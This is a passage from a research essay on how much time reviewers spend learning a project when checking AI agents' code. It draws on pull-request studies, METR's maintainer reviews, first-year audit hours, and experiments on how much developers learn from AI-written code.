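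No-review rates also depend heavily on which repositories researchers include and what they count as a review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests by agents in repositories with at least 100 stars. In the repositories that also had pull requests by people, 29% of agents' changes and 35% of people's had no recorded review, and people visibly took part in reviewing about 30% of each. Much of the apparent neglect therefore comes from differences between repositories. The study also counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed, so a maintainer who knows the code well, reads a change carefully and merges it without comment would look the same in this data as one who never opened it.

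### Time to merge and time spent reviewing

Russo acknowledges that waiting time is a poor measure of review time. One reason is that it includes the time the author spends revising the code, which may be much shorter for an agent than for a person.

Suppose a reviewer reads a change three times, for ten minutes each time, and the author revises it after the first two readings. The change merges after four and a half hours if the author is a person who takes two hours over each revision, and after 40 minutes if the author is an agent that takes five. The reviewer spends half an hour on it in both cases, but the time to merge differs nearly sevenfold. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the reviewer always responds at once.

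Merge times also leave out pull requests that nobody merges. An outsider might spend two hours reviewing one, fail to work out whether the change is safe, and close it. Those two hours wouldn't affect the median time to merge, even though the reviewer may have spent almost all of them learning the project.

### Comments on agents' code

Researchers have also looked for extra effort in reviewers' comments. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 278,790 review conversations, each about a particular block of changed code, in 300 open-source projects. Conversations started by a person had 11.8% more comments when they were about an agent's code than when they were about a person's, an average of about 1.97 compared with 1.76. The difference is small in absolute terms, roughly one extra comment for every five conversations.

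The count also includes the agents' own replies. Agents replied in about two thirds of the conversations, so people wrote at most about 1.3 of the average 1.97 comments. The average of 1.76 comments on people's code also includes replies from the people who wrote the code, so neither average isolates the reviewer's work. Some of the extra comments have nothing to do with learning a project. In one 16-turn conversation, a reviewer asked an agent to move part of a change into a separate pull request, and the agent agreed but then couldn't create one.

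Zhong and colleagues classed 31% of people's opening comments on human-written code as attempts to understand it, such as questions about context or the reasons for a design, compared with 17% on agents' code. This might suggest that missing context isn't the main difficulty with agents' work, since reviewers would presumably ask more of these questions if it were. But a developer who directed the agent has less to ask, and a reviewer may see little point in asking an agent why the project works as it does.

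People gave agents more instructions instead. About 33% of their comments on agents' code made a suggestion without asking a question or pointing out a weakness, compared with 12% on people's code. Duma and colleagues similarly found that 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an AI agent, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. A reviewer has to know what a project needs before giving useful instructions, so many of these reviewers probably already had that context. If so, the conversations are poor evidence of how an outsider would have done.

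Counts of comments can also rise for reasons that have little to do with agents. *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (Li, Ye and Olowoniyi, 2026) found that comments per merged pull request rose about fourfold in vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running language models, while the typical size of a change stayed the same. The paper didn't separate agents' changes from people's. In a typical month since January 2025, about 40% of the people whose changes were merged were new to the project, so maintainers may just have had more to explain.

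### Review load inside one company

Company records can show what happens when colleagues have to review most of agents' work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

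The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, AI tools reviewed 84% of pull requests, up from about 19%.

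Although a smaller share of pull requests received a written comment from a reviewer, the total grew so much that the number with comments rose by a factor of about 3.1 × 21/39 = 1.7. The number of reviewers rose by only slightly less, so each reviewer commented on about as many changes as before. He and colleagues similarly report that the median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. There seems to have been a limit to how many changes a person could review closely. Time spent learning context may contribute to that limit, as may time spent reading the code, but the records don't separate the two.

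After the goal was announced, AI-authored pull requests at this company took about 20% longer than others to go from the first human review to a merge. This comparison is between changes by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size. AI-authored changes also drew about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision. Reviewers may have spent more time understanding them without finding more to correct.

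Public repositories show the opposite pattern, perhaps because of who reviews the changes. He and colleagues measured time from the first review or comment by someone other than the author, whereas in public repositories the operator is often the only reviewer of an agent's change. Agents' work may therefore merge quickly when the reviewer already has the context and slowly when a colleague has to acquire it. But the evidence is indirect. The company may have applied its AI label to harder work, and by the end the unlabelled changes were a small and possibly unusual minority. The 20% also includes time spent waiting between comments.

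Another result suggests that older code remained harder to change. In repositories created since 2022, developers opened about 44% more pull requests after they adopted AI. In older repositories the increase was 12%, which was not statistically significant. Old code is more likely to depend on decisions that nobody wrote down, as in the billing example. However, the newer repositories also used more modern technology, and the result is about how many changes developers made, not how long reviews took.

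The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise despite the thinner human review. This is reassuring about sudden failures, but less so about problems caused by missing context. For example, a second retry mechanism can work well, so nobody has an immediate reason to remove it.

The AI reviews were probably a poor replacement for reviews by people who knew the project. In the open-source projects that Zhong and colleagues studied, authors adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions that people made and 16.6% of those that AI reviewers made. People's suggestions were adopted most often, 76% of the time, when they passed on knowledge such as a project's conventions or recently renamed parts of the code. AI reviewers rarely made such suggestions. When Zhong and colleagues examined a sample of rejected AI suggestions, the most common problem was incorrect code that would have broken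 the program or conflicted with how the project worked.

### Changes that pass tests but fail review

An outsider could avoid learning the project by trusting the automated tests. METR's March 2026 study of merge decisions suggests how much they would miss. METR asked four maintainers of three open-source Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 pull requests by AI models, nearly all of which had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. They did not know whether a person or an AI model had written each change.

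After adjusting for that 68%, METR estimated that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. An outsider who approved every passing change would need almost no time to learn the project, but would approve about twice as many changes as the maintainers by this adjusted measure.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection, and the reasons differ in how much project knowledge they require:

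- **The change broke other code.** A reviewer has to know what else depends on the changed lines, although a project's usual automated checks, which the maintainers lacked in this study, would catch some of these cases.
- **The code was of poor quality.** This includes code that ignored the project's standards, which an outsider would have to learn, but also code that was merely long-winded, which any competent programmer could see.
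- **The change did not fix the problem or had bugs.** A good outsider could find many of these faults, but sometimes he would need to know how the project intends a feature to behave.

Each category mixes faults that an outsider could see with faults that an outsider might miss, so METR's results can't show what share of the rejections depended on project context. But they show that context can matter even in very small changes. The human-written solutions to these issues averaged about 17 changed lines, far fewer than an agent might produce in a long run.

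Knowing a project doesn't settle every review decision. Maintainers approved only 68% of the changes that their own projects had once accepted, though they rated most of the ones they rejected as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. Some standards may have changed since the original decisions, and others may be matters of taste. An outsider who learned everything in the repository would still sometimes disagree with the maintainer.

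METR doesn't claim that agents can't pass review. The models had one attempt each, without the feedback a human contributor would get, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now about a year old. It made fewer code quality mistakes than its predecessor, so the share of changes that pass the tests but fail review may well be lower today.

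### What reviewers say they have to reconstruct

Reviewers' accounts help explain where the extra effort might go. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 239 practitioners from 31 countries described how they handle AI-authored pull requests. They didn't reject them automatically, but their willingness to review one depended on whether it had a limited scope, a rationale grounded in the project, evidence beyond automated tests, a contributor who answered questions, and someone to maintain the code after merging.

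The researchers use "reviewability debt" for the work that falls on reviewers when the rationale, validation or ownership is missing. It covers more than the time spent learning the project, so a reviewer who knows the project perfectly well can still face a large debt. A missing rationale adds to the context a reviewer has to find, which raises K in the formula T = K(1 − f) + r. Missing validation mostly raises the judging time r, because even a maintainer who knows the whole project would have to test the change. Missing ownership may add little work during the review, but it leaves the team with code that nobody has agreed to maintain.

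A companion paper, apparently based on the same survey, looks at trust. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked matching questions about human-authored and AI-authored pull requests. About 65% of respondents said they initially trusted AI-authored ones less, and 61% said they required more evidence. Some of the other differences were just as large:

| Respondents' answer | Human-authored | AI-authored |
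|---|---|---|
| Their own reasoning through critical cases is sufficient evidence | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| They would block approval if still uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Unclear ownership is a reason to pause the review | 14.6% | 29.3% |

For AI-authored changes, respondents also put less weight on the author's track record and knowledge of that part of the system, and more on the expertise of the person who prompted the AI and on whether the change was limited in size. This affects how much of the project a reviewer has to learn, because she can normally rely on some of the author's knowledge. If a colleague who has maintained the payment code for ten years changes the retry rules, the reviewer may reasonably assume that he knows about the contract with the bank. She can't assume that about an agent, so she has to check for herself or find someone who knows. Respondents said that they gave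 more priority to checking context when the author was an AI, and that they more often rewrote part of the logic themselves to verify it.

Reviewers may describe their own behavior inaccurately, just as developers in METR's trial misjudged AI's effect on their speed. Asking about people and AI side by side may also encourage respondents to report a difference. The experiments that Rahman and colleagues cite give mixed results. Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept code revisions labelled as written by a person or an AI, and found no statistically supported effect of the label. Tang and colleagues found that 28 students put more effort into some checks when they knew that a language model had written the code. Neither experiment tested whether people take longer to review AI-written code in a project they don't know.

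None of the studies in this section measures how the time spent reviewing long agent tasks varies with the reviewer's knowledge of the project. Pull request histories alone can't show this, because they record when a reviewer comments or approves a change but not when she starts reading. They could help measure familiarity by showing how often each reviewer had changed or reviewed the same files before. Researchers would have to combine that history with screen recordings or timed reviews.

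## First-year audits as evidence from another profession

Auditors record how many hours they spend on each client, so auditing has the data on review time that pull request histories lack. An audit is also a review of long work that other people did. A company's staff keep its books and prepare its annual accounts, and an outside accounting firm checks whether the accounts give a fair picture. When a company changes auditors, the new firm's staff know how to audit but don't yet know the company.

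Since 1975, Italian law has required companies to change auditors periodically to protect the auditors' independence. This gives Italy something close to a natural experiment for comparing new and returning auditors. If companies changed auditors only after a quarrel or a bad year, the comparison would be misleading, because those audits might take longer anyway. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2016) reports that an Italian auditor serves a three-year term that the company can renew twice, so the auditor must leave after nine years at the latest. The company still chooses the replacement.

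### What a new auditor has to do

New auditors begin by learning how the company earns its money, which systems record its sales and payments, and what controls it has, such as a rule that two people must approve any large payment. They need this knowledge to decide where errors are likely and what to test. Returning auditors update it every year, mostly by finding out what has changed. In a survey for *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), a US General Accounting Office report to Congress, about 95% of the larger accounting firms said that such knowledge was of great or very great importance for detecting serious errors.

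A new auditor also has to check the opening balances, the figures that the company carries over from the previous year. Suppose a shop chain starts the year with $10 million of stock, buys $50 million more and ends with $12 million. The goods it sold cost $48 million (10 + 50 − 12). If the opening stock was worth only $8 million, the goods sold cost $46 million, and the accounts understate the year's profit by $2 million. A returning auditor checked the $10 million a year ago, when it was the closing figure, but a new auditor can't count last year's stock because the company has sold most of it.

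ISA 510, the international standard on initial audits, requires new auditors to obtain evidence about the opening balances. They can review the previous auditor's papers, test the balances directly, or check whether their work on the current year also supports those balances. For example, if customers paid their old bills during the year, the company was probably right to count those bills as money owed to it.

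The third task is to consult the previous auditor. Under the initial audit standard set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors of US public companies, the new firm starts this before accepting the job. With the client's permission, the firm asks its predecessor about management's integrity, any disagreements over the accounts and why the company is changing auditors. It normally also asks to see the predecessor's working papers.

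Only some of this work is learning context. Checking the opening balances mostly means judging old work again, so it counts toward r in the formula T = K(1 − f) + r. The extra hours in a first audit therefore somewhat overstate the time auditors spend learning about the client. An outside code reviewer would have similar extra work if she couldn't trust the existing code that an agent's change relies on.

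### Why fees are misleading

Most research on first audits uses fees, which companies often have to publish, rather than hours, which accounting firms usually keep private. Fees are a poor substitute because a new auditor may charge less than the work costs. Barua, Lennox and Raghunandan (2019), in *Are audit fees discounted in initial year audit engagements?*, trace the standard explanation for this discount to Linda DeAngelo's 1981 model. In her model, auditors compete freely for clients, but changing auditors is costly, so an auditor who already has a client can charge more than the work costs. Rival firms know this and offer a low first-year fee to win the client.

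A simplified two-year version shows how this hides the cost of learning. Let c be the cost of a repeat audit, s the extra start-up cost for a new auditor, and w the client's own cost of switching. In the second year, a rival would have to charge at least c + s, and the client would also have to pay w to switch. The existing auditor can therefore charge up to c + s + w, which leaves a profit of s + w. Firms compete for that profit by cutting the first-year fee until they break even over the two years:

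first-year fee = (c + s) − (s + w) = c − w

The first-year fee does not depend on the start-up cost. Suppose c is 1,000 hours of work, s is 200 and w is equivalent to 50. The new auditor works 1,200 hours in the first year for a fee worth 950 hours, and 1,000 hours in the second for a fee worth 1,250. If learning about the client took 400 hours instead of 200, the first-year fee would still be worth 950. A researcher who looked only at first-year fees would conclude that new auditors had less work than returning ones, and could not tell which clients were harder to learn.

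About 85% of the larger accounting firms told GAO that they were more likely to absorb their extra first-year costs than to pass them on to clients, and several said they recovered the money over later years. Published fees may also mislead because US companies that change auditors partway through a year have to disclose only the new auditor's fee, even though the old auditor has usually reviewed some of the quarterly accounts. Barua and colleagues studied 3,102 first-year audits between 2004 and 2015 and found that 62% of the companies left out the old auditor's fee. After they corrected for this, the first-year discount disappeared and first-year fees were higher than normal.

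DeAngelo's argument may thus explain less of the published fee data than researchers had thought. Recorded hours can have the same problem, since a firm that takes over in the autumn does less than a full year's work. If anything, the recorded hours would understate the time a full first-year audit takes.

### How much longer a first audit takes

The best estimate comes from Italy, where Cameran, Marra and Pettinicchio (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, found that new auditors spent 17% more hours than normal in their first year with a client and charged 16% less. Their pay per hour was therefore about 28% lower than normal (0.84/1.17 = 0.72). Later fees were higher than normal and more than made up for the discount, much as DeAngelo's model predicts.

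GAO's figures are higher, but they come from opinions rather than timesheets. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress asked GAO to study whether the United States should also force companies to change auditors. GAO surveyed all 97 accounting firms with at least ten public clients, and 74 replied. It also surveyed a sample of the 1,000 largest companies, and 201 finance chiefs replied. GAO estimated from the most common answers that a first audit would cost the accounting firm 21% to 39% more than a repeat audit.

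GAO also published a much larger estimate, of 43% to 128%, which includes the audit firm's marketing, the company's search for an auditor and the time its staff spend helping the new auditor. Of these, only the staff's help relates to learning the client's business, and GAO put it at 11% to 39% of the first-year fee. If a repeat audit costs 100, the first audit costs 121 to 139, and the help adds 13 to 54. The table shows each increase as a share of the first-year total, calculated with the formula from the opening section, 1 − 1/R.

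| What the estimate covers | First-year increase | Share of first-year total |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' hours in Italy (Cameran and colleagues) | 17% | 15% |
| Accounting firm's costs (GAO) | 21–39% | 17–28% |
| The same, plus help from the client's staff | 34–93% | 26–48% |
| The same, plus marketing and selection | 43–128% | 30–56% |

The shares and the third row are calculated from the published figures. Learning the client would take up most of a first audit only if that audit took more than twice as long as a repeat one. Only the last row reaches that level, and it includes work from which the auditor learns nothing. The people GAO surveyed also had a reason to guess high, since nearly all of them thought forced changes of auditor would cost more than they were worth. GAO warned that its calculation was illustrative, not representative.

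Returning auditors don't know everything about a client, so the 15% for Italy is probably a little low. If they start each year with 80% of the context they need, the same 17% difference implies that a complete newcomer spends 18% of the first audit on context. If they start with only 50%, the newcomer's share is 29%, which is still well under half of the work.

Studies in the United States found effects in the same direction. *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) used confidential PCAOB data on more than 3,300 clients of six large accounting firms between 2008 and 2014. In the 431 cases where a company changed firms, the new auditor worked many more hours than the previous one and charged substantially lower fees. These changes were rare and mostly voluntary, so some of the companies may have been in trouble. *Audit Firm Tenure, Non-Audit Services,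 and Internal Assessments of Audit Quality* (Bell, Causholli and Knechel, 2015) also found lower fees and more effort in the first year.

Older studies found no difference in hours. O'Keefe, Simunic and Stein (1994), in *The Production of Audit Services*, examined one large firm's audits. According to Gist (2008), in *An Analysis Of Firm Level Auditor Tenure On Audit Hours*, they used audits from 1989 and found that hours depended on the client's size, complexity and risk, but not on how long the firm had been its auditor. Gist repeated the analysis on 75 audits by four international firms and got the same result. Only about nine of those were first audits, so the analysis could easily have missed a difference of 17%. O'Keefe and colleagues had a much larger sample, so their result is harder to dismiss. A new auditor might record no extra hours because there was little to learn, or because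 the firm stopped at its usual budget without learning enough.

*Evidence of Organizational Learning and Organizational Forgetting from Financial Statement Audits* reports that one international firm needed fewer hours as it repeated a client's audit, with most of the reduction coming early and among senior staff. Junior staff barely got faster. This is likely because they do routine checks that are similar at every company, while senior staff decide what to check and whether an explanation is believable. If code review works the same way, knowing the project matters most for the parts of a review that a team would be most reluctant to delegate.

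More than 83% of the larger firms and companies that gave GAO a view thought an auditor needed extra resources to learn about a client for two to three years or longer, so the first-year increase leaves out some of the learning. CFO's *Should length of tenure for a company’s auditor make a difference* reports that the delay before the auditor's report was about 6% shorter in an auditor's third year than in the first, and 16% shorter by the ninth, which also suggests slow learning. But this delay, like the time to merge, includes waiting as well as work.

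### Larger clients

The time auditors take to learn an organisation doesn't seem to grow in proportion to its size, though the evidence is poor. If it did, auditors of large companies would need an enormous number of extra hours in their first year.

In Gist's data, a client with ten times the assets but the same complexity and risk took only about 1.8 times as many audit hours. Auditors test samples of transactions, so they don't need ten times as many tests for ten times as many sales. If first audits took 17% longer at every size, the larger client's extra hours would also be only about 1.8 times the smaller client's. Clients with more subsidiaries or sites took more hours even at the same size, so structure matters for audits as well as for software.

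Gist then let the effect of being new vary with the client's size. The resulting equation puts the difference in total hours between a first audit and one by a firm in its fourth year or later at

ln(first-year hours / later hours) = 1.398 − 0.144 · ln(assets in thousands of dollars)

For a client with $1 million in assets, the right-hand side is 1.398 − 0.995 = 0.403, so a first audit takes about 50% longer. The difference disappears at about $16.5 million. For the median client, with $68 million, the first audit takes 18% less time. The two first-year terms were statistically significant for partners and senior staff but not for total hours, and Gist didn't find the evidence for learning convincing.

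If part of the learning takes a fixed number of hours, the percentage should be smaller at larger clients. But learning can't explain why new auditors would spend less time than experienced ones. Gist suggests that firms with more experience of a large, complex client may recognise that it needs more work. New auditors, like the programmers in Naur's group B, may not know what they have missed. If so, their hours understate how much context an auditor needs for a large client.

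### What new auditors miss

Several measures suggest that first audits are worse as well as longer. Cameran and colleagues found that in Italy, the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a forced change of auditor than later in the auditor's tenure. An earlier Italian study, reported in Accountancy Age's *Study backs fears over auditor rotation*, found that the stock market regulator was more likely to caution auditors in their first year with a company than in any other. In the United States, Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds (2002) found lower-quality financial reports when an auditor had been with a company for two or three years than when it had been there for four to eight.

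These studies judge an audit by the client's accounts, which could be poor for reasons the auditor can't control. Bell and colleagues used a more direct measure, a large accounting firm's internal reviews of 265 of its US audits (described in the University of Kentucky's *Have you kept your auditor too long*). First-year audits tended to get lower grades, but quality improved soon afterwards. Gipper and colleagues likewise found that PCAOB inspectors were more likely to report faults in audits after a company changed audit firms.

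In the same PCAOB data, new auditors were also more likely to report serious weaknesses in a client's controls, which Gipper and colleagues interpret as a benefit of a fresh look. Similarly, an outside code reviewer might question a habit that maintainers no longer notice, while missing a dependency they would catch.

Preparation time seems to matter a great deal for new auditors. *Does the Timing of Auditor Changes Affect Audit Quality?* compared companies by when they hired a new auditor. Companies that hired one before the end of the third quarter had audits as good as those of companies that kept their auditor. Those that waited until the fourth quarter or later were more likely to publish accounts containing errors, though other problems at companies that change auditors so late may also contribute. Still, the result suggests that a newcomer can do a good first review if they don't have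 to do their learning just before the deadline.

Comparisons like these can mislead because companies that keep an auditor for decades may simply be easier to audit. Zhou, Weber and Wen (2024) point out in *Selection bias in audit firm tenure research* that earlier studies tended to compare different clients instead of following each one over time. Studying forced changes of audit firm reduces this problem, and Cameran and Pettinicchio (2026) conclude from recent research on such changes that they have limited or negative effects on quality. The first-year deficit is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain.

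The worse results of new auditors in Italy also suggest that the 17% is too low. These auditors would probably have needed more time than they spent to match people who already had the context, as would METR's contractors when they scored solutions.

### Why the ratio is so much lower than METR's

In the Italian figures, new auditors took 1.17 times as long as returning auditors, whereas METR's contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. Much of this difference arises because audits take far longer than the issues METR studied. METR's contractors needed an average of about 80 extra minutes per issue, which would add only a quarter of one percent to the median audit in Gist's sample, which took 556 hours.

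A fixed amount of time to learn the project is only part of the explanation, however. A 17% increase on a 556-hour audit is about 95 hours, roughly 70 times what the contractors needed. Auditors evidently have more to learn about a company than a contractor has to learn about one plotting step, and several members of the team have to learn it. But the audit is thousands of times as long as the issues that took maintainers five minutes. The exact figures mean little because the data come from different countries and professions. Still, the comparison suggests that longer work requires more context, but less than proportionally more, a question that Albanie's argument about onboarding left open.

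Auditors also benefit from accounting rules that make companies' accounts similar. A new auditor finds stock, debts and unpaid bills under familiar headings and knows which rules the company should have followed in valuing them. Programming languages and popular frameworks make code somewhat uniform too, but a reviewer can't consult a general standard to learn where a particular company keeps its retry logic or which cards it mustn't retry.

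The previous auditor's papers are another advantage because they show what the auditor checked and found, and which matters caused trouble. The larger firms in GAO's survey generally saw more value in better access to the previous team and its papers than in additional tests. That was their opinion, and nobody timed audits with and without the papers, so we don't know how much of the low ratio this access explains.

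The reviewer of the billing change has few of these advantages. The project has its own conventions and may have no record of what earlier reviewers checked. An auditor in Italy who spends a day learning why a client treats certain payments differently can also use that knowledge for up to nine years, while an outsider who reviews a single pull request uses what they learn about the project only once.

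## How familiarity fades when agents write most of the code

Maintainers usually learn a project by working on it, much as auditors know a returning client from last year's audit. A developer who writes a retry mechanism for card payments has to find out where the project keeps such logic, what depends on it and why the old version stopped retrying certain cards. If she asks an agent to write the code instead, she may learn very little of this.

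In the formula T = K(1 − f) + r, this lowers the familiarity f of people who already work on the project. Suppose that changes to the code replace a share c of the context a maintainer needs each month, and that she learns a share g of the new context. Her familiarity at the end of the month is then

f(new) = (1 − c) · f(old) + c · g

Over time f moves towards g, wherever it started. In the billing example, K is 6 hours and r is 2. If c is 5% a month, a maintainer who learns 90% of the new context by writing her own code stays at f = 0.9. If she hands the writing to agents and learns only 40%, her reviews gradually come to resemble an outsider's:

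| Time since agents took over | Familiarity | Hours on context | Total hours | Context share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 23% |
| 1 year | 0.67 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 50% |
| 2 years | 0.55 | 2.7 | 4.7 | 58% |
| Eventually | 0.40 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 64% |
| Outsider, for comparison | 0 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 75% |

The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out forgetting. If agents also double the pace of change, so that c is 10%, she reaches 0.54 after one year instead of two. *Epistemological Debt* (2026) similarly distinguishes never having understood a system from having an understanding that no longer matches it. A low g means developers don't build the understanding, and a high c means what they know goes out of date sooner.

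### How much people learn from code an AI wrote

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, came close to measuring g. Their 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java method alone and another with an AI chat assistant, and read the description of a third task without solving it. The researchers then planted errors in both methods and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and timed how long participants took to find them. Participants didn't know in advance that they would be tested this way.

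After adjustment for experience and other differences, they needed 32.5 seconds per error in code they had written alone, 41.6 seconds in code they had written with AI and 87.2 seconds in code they had never seen. If unseen code has a familiarity of 0 and self-written code has 1, the AI-assisted code has (87.2 − 41.6)/(87.2 − 32.5) = 0.83. The unadjusted averages give 0.67. Oertel and colleagues don't calculate these familiarity scores, but they suggest that people who write code with a chat assistant learn most of what they would have learned by writing it alone.

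Participants also saved much more time than they lost. Writing the code took about 14.5 minutes with AI and 24.7 without, and searching the AI-assisted code for errors then took 30 seconds longer. At that rate, a developer could return to the code 20 times before losing the ten minutes she had saved. However, participants found fewer of the errors in AI-assisted code, 80% compared with 88.5% in their own.

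An agent would probably leave people with less than 0.83. The experiment used a fairly small model that always failed one of the three tasks on the first attempt when the researchers tested it, so participants often had to work on its output. Those who relied heavily on the chat and engaged little with the task understood significantly less. Ten participants said they had checked the generated code only superficially.

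Anthropic's randomized trial, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), found a clearer loss. 52 developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half could use an AI chat assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper also gives the gap as 17%, but the 4.15 points it reports on a 27-point quiz come to 15%. The AI group also wasn't significantly faster at the tasks.

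The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. The median developer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, and the median developer with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think people learned from fixing these errors themselves.

How people used the assistant mattered more than whether they had it. Twelve of them mostly had it write or debug their code, and averaged between 24% and 39% on the quiz, depending on how they used it. Another twelve asked only conceptual questions, or asked for explanations along with the code, and averaged between 65% and 86%, about as well as the group without AI. Two of these twelve had the assistant generate the code, as the heaviest users did, but then asked it questions until they understood the code. The groups were very small, however. People also chose their own approach, so those who asked questions may have been more interested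 in learning.

Trio works the same way in every project, so knowing it is general expertise rather than context. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring context by testing 15 graduate students on an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines. The students added one feature without AI, then another with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. With Copilot, they finished the first part of the task in half the time and passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests, compared with 4.2 without it. They scored 48% on questions about the codebase with Copilot and 52% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

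The students had spent half an hour in the same codebase before they used Copilot, so they should have understood it better the second time. They didn't, which is a bad sign, although 15 people are too few to rule out a modest gain. One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first answer and had one of the lower comprehension scores. Students who scored above the middle went back 4.7 times as often as the rest to look at code after writing it, but they may already have been better programmers.

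Few experiments have tested agents rather than chat assistants. Oertel and colleagues cite one by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built a website. Students who used an agent scored substantially lower on questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot. According to Qiao and colleagues, the agent's users also had no advantage when they later had to extend the website without help. Another experiment, by Alakmeh and colleagues, had 21 participants and found no major difference in understanding between working with and without AI.

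### Making people explain the code

In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, Sankaranarayanan (2026) tried to raise g with an "explanation gate". He gave 78 novices up to 90 minutes to build a web application for scheduling courses. One group worked without AI and another used it freely. The third had to explain each block of generated code before the editor would insert it, and a second AI model rejected explanations that merely restated the code. He then took away the AI, planted a bug in each application and gave everyone 30 minutes to fix it.

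| Group | Average building time | Fixed the bug |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 88 minutes | 18 of 26 |
| Unrestricted AI | 48 minutes | 6 of 26 |
| AI with explanation gate | 65 minutes | 16 of 26 |

The gate added about 16 minutes to building time, and ten more people could repair their own program afterwards. The six who could do so after unrestricted use had asked an average of 4.2 questions about how the code worked, compared with 0.4 among those who failed.

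But the gate may have shown people where to look for the bug. It tested people on how the code handled state updates, meaning how the application keeps track of its data, and the planted bug was a fault in that handling. Most of the people in the gate group who fixed the bug said they knew where to look only because of the gate. A bug elsewhere would have been a fairer test. The group without AI is also hard to compare, because it had completed only 42% of the requirements and so probably had less code to search.

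Research on AI and learning in general is just as divided. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people, some of whom had learned with AI, took a test without it. Access to AI while learning raised scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. The paper also describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. In both cases, people who asked for explanations or hints did better than those who asked for finished answers.

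### From one hour to several years

These experiments estimate what someone has learned from one piece of work shortly after finishing it. They don't show how far a maintainer's familiarity falls over two years, and there are reasons to think the decline could be larger or smaller than they suggest.

People forget code they wrote themselves. A developer who returns to her own retry mechanism after a year may remember it little better than one an agent wrote, so a gap measured within an hour of the work probably overstates the lasting difference. Novices may also learn less from reading generated code than a maintainer who knows the rest of the system, because she can see at once which module the agent has used and what it has left out.

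On the other hand, participants in an experiment have one small program to think about. A maintainer may have dozens of changes waiting, all passing their tests, and much less reason to study each one. If she learns very little from each, her familiarity with the project can fall a long way before she gets a change she can't judge.

The longer studies measure other things. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use went with slower growth in skill, but not among users linked to the teams of two leading student competitions. The study measured general skill, which mainly affects the judging time r. Slow improvement may have led people to use AI, rather than the reverse.

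Qiao and colleagues also cite a 2025 study (separate from the company records described earlier) in which He and colleagues examined projects that adopted an AI coding tool. The projects sped up for only the first two months, while their code stayed more complex. Developers would slow down in this way if they no longer knew their code, but the added complexity would also slow down developers who knew it well.

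No study seems to have tracked what developers know about one codebase over months of working with agents. Oertel and colleagues' test would suit such a study. Every few months, a company could plant errors in copies of its own code and time how long developers take to find them in parts they had written, parts they had directed an agent to write and parts they had never touched.

### Developers who lost track of their own projects

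Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, described a student team in *How Generative and Agentic AI Shift Concern from Technical Debt to Cognitive Debt* (2026). By the seventh or eighth week of her course, the team couldn't make even simple changes without breaking something. The students first blamed messy code. When Storey questioned them further, none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. She calls this cognitive debt and, following Naur, treats it as the loss of a shared theory of the program.

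Storey doesn't say how much of this team's code AI had written, though many people now cite the team as a warning about AI. Students in a hurry could lose track of a project without AI. She also acknowledges that the code may have been messy, so we can't attribute all of the team's trouble to missing knowledge.

Willison (2026) gives a clearer example of how agents can reduce a programmer's familiarity with a project. He had agents write entire features without reviewing how they worked, and he got lost in his own projects. Each new feature became harder to reason about, and he could no longer decide confidently what to do next. He was an experienced programmer and had commissioned the code himself, so neither inexperience nor a colleague's departure explains the loss. But we can't tell from his account how much familiarity he would have kept if he had read the code.

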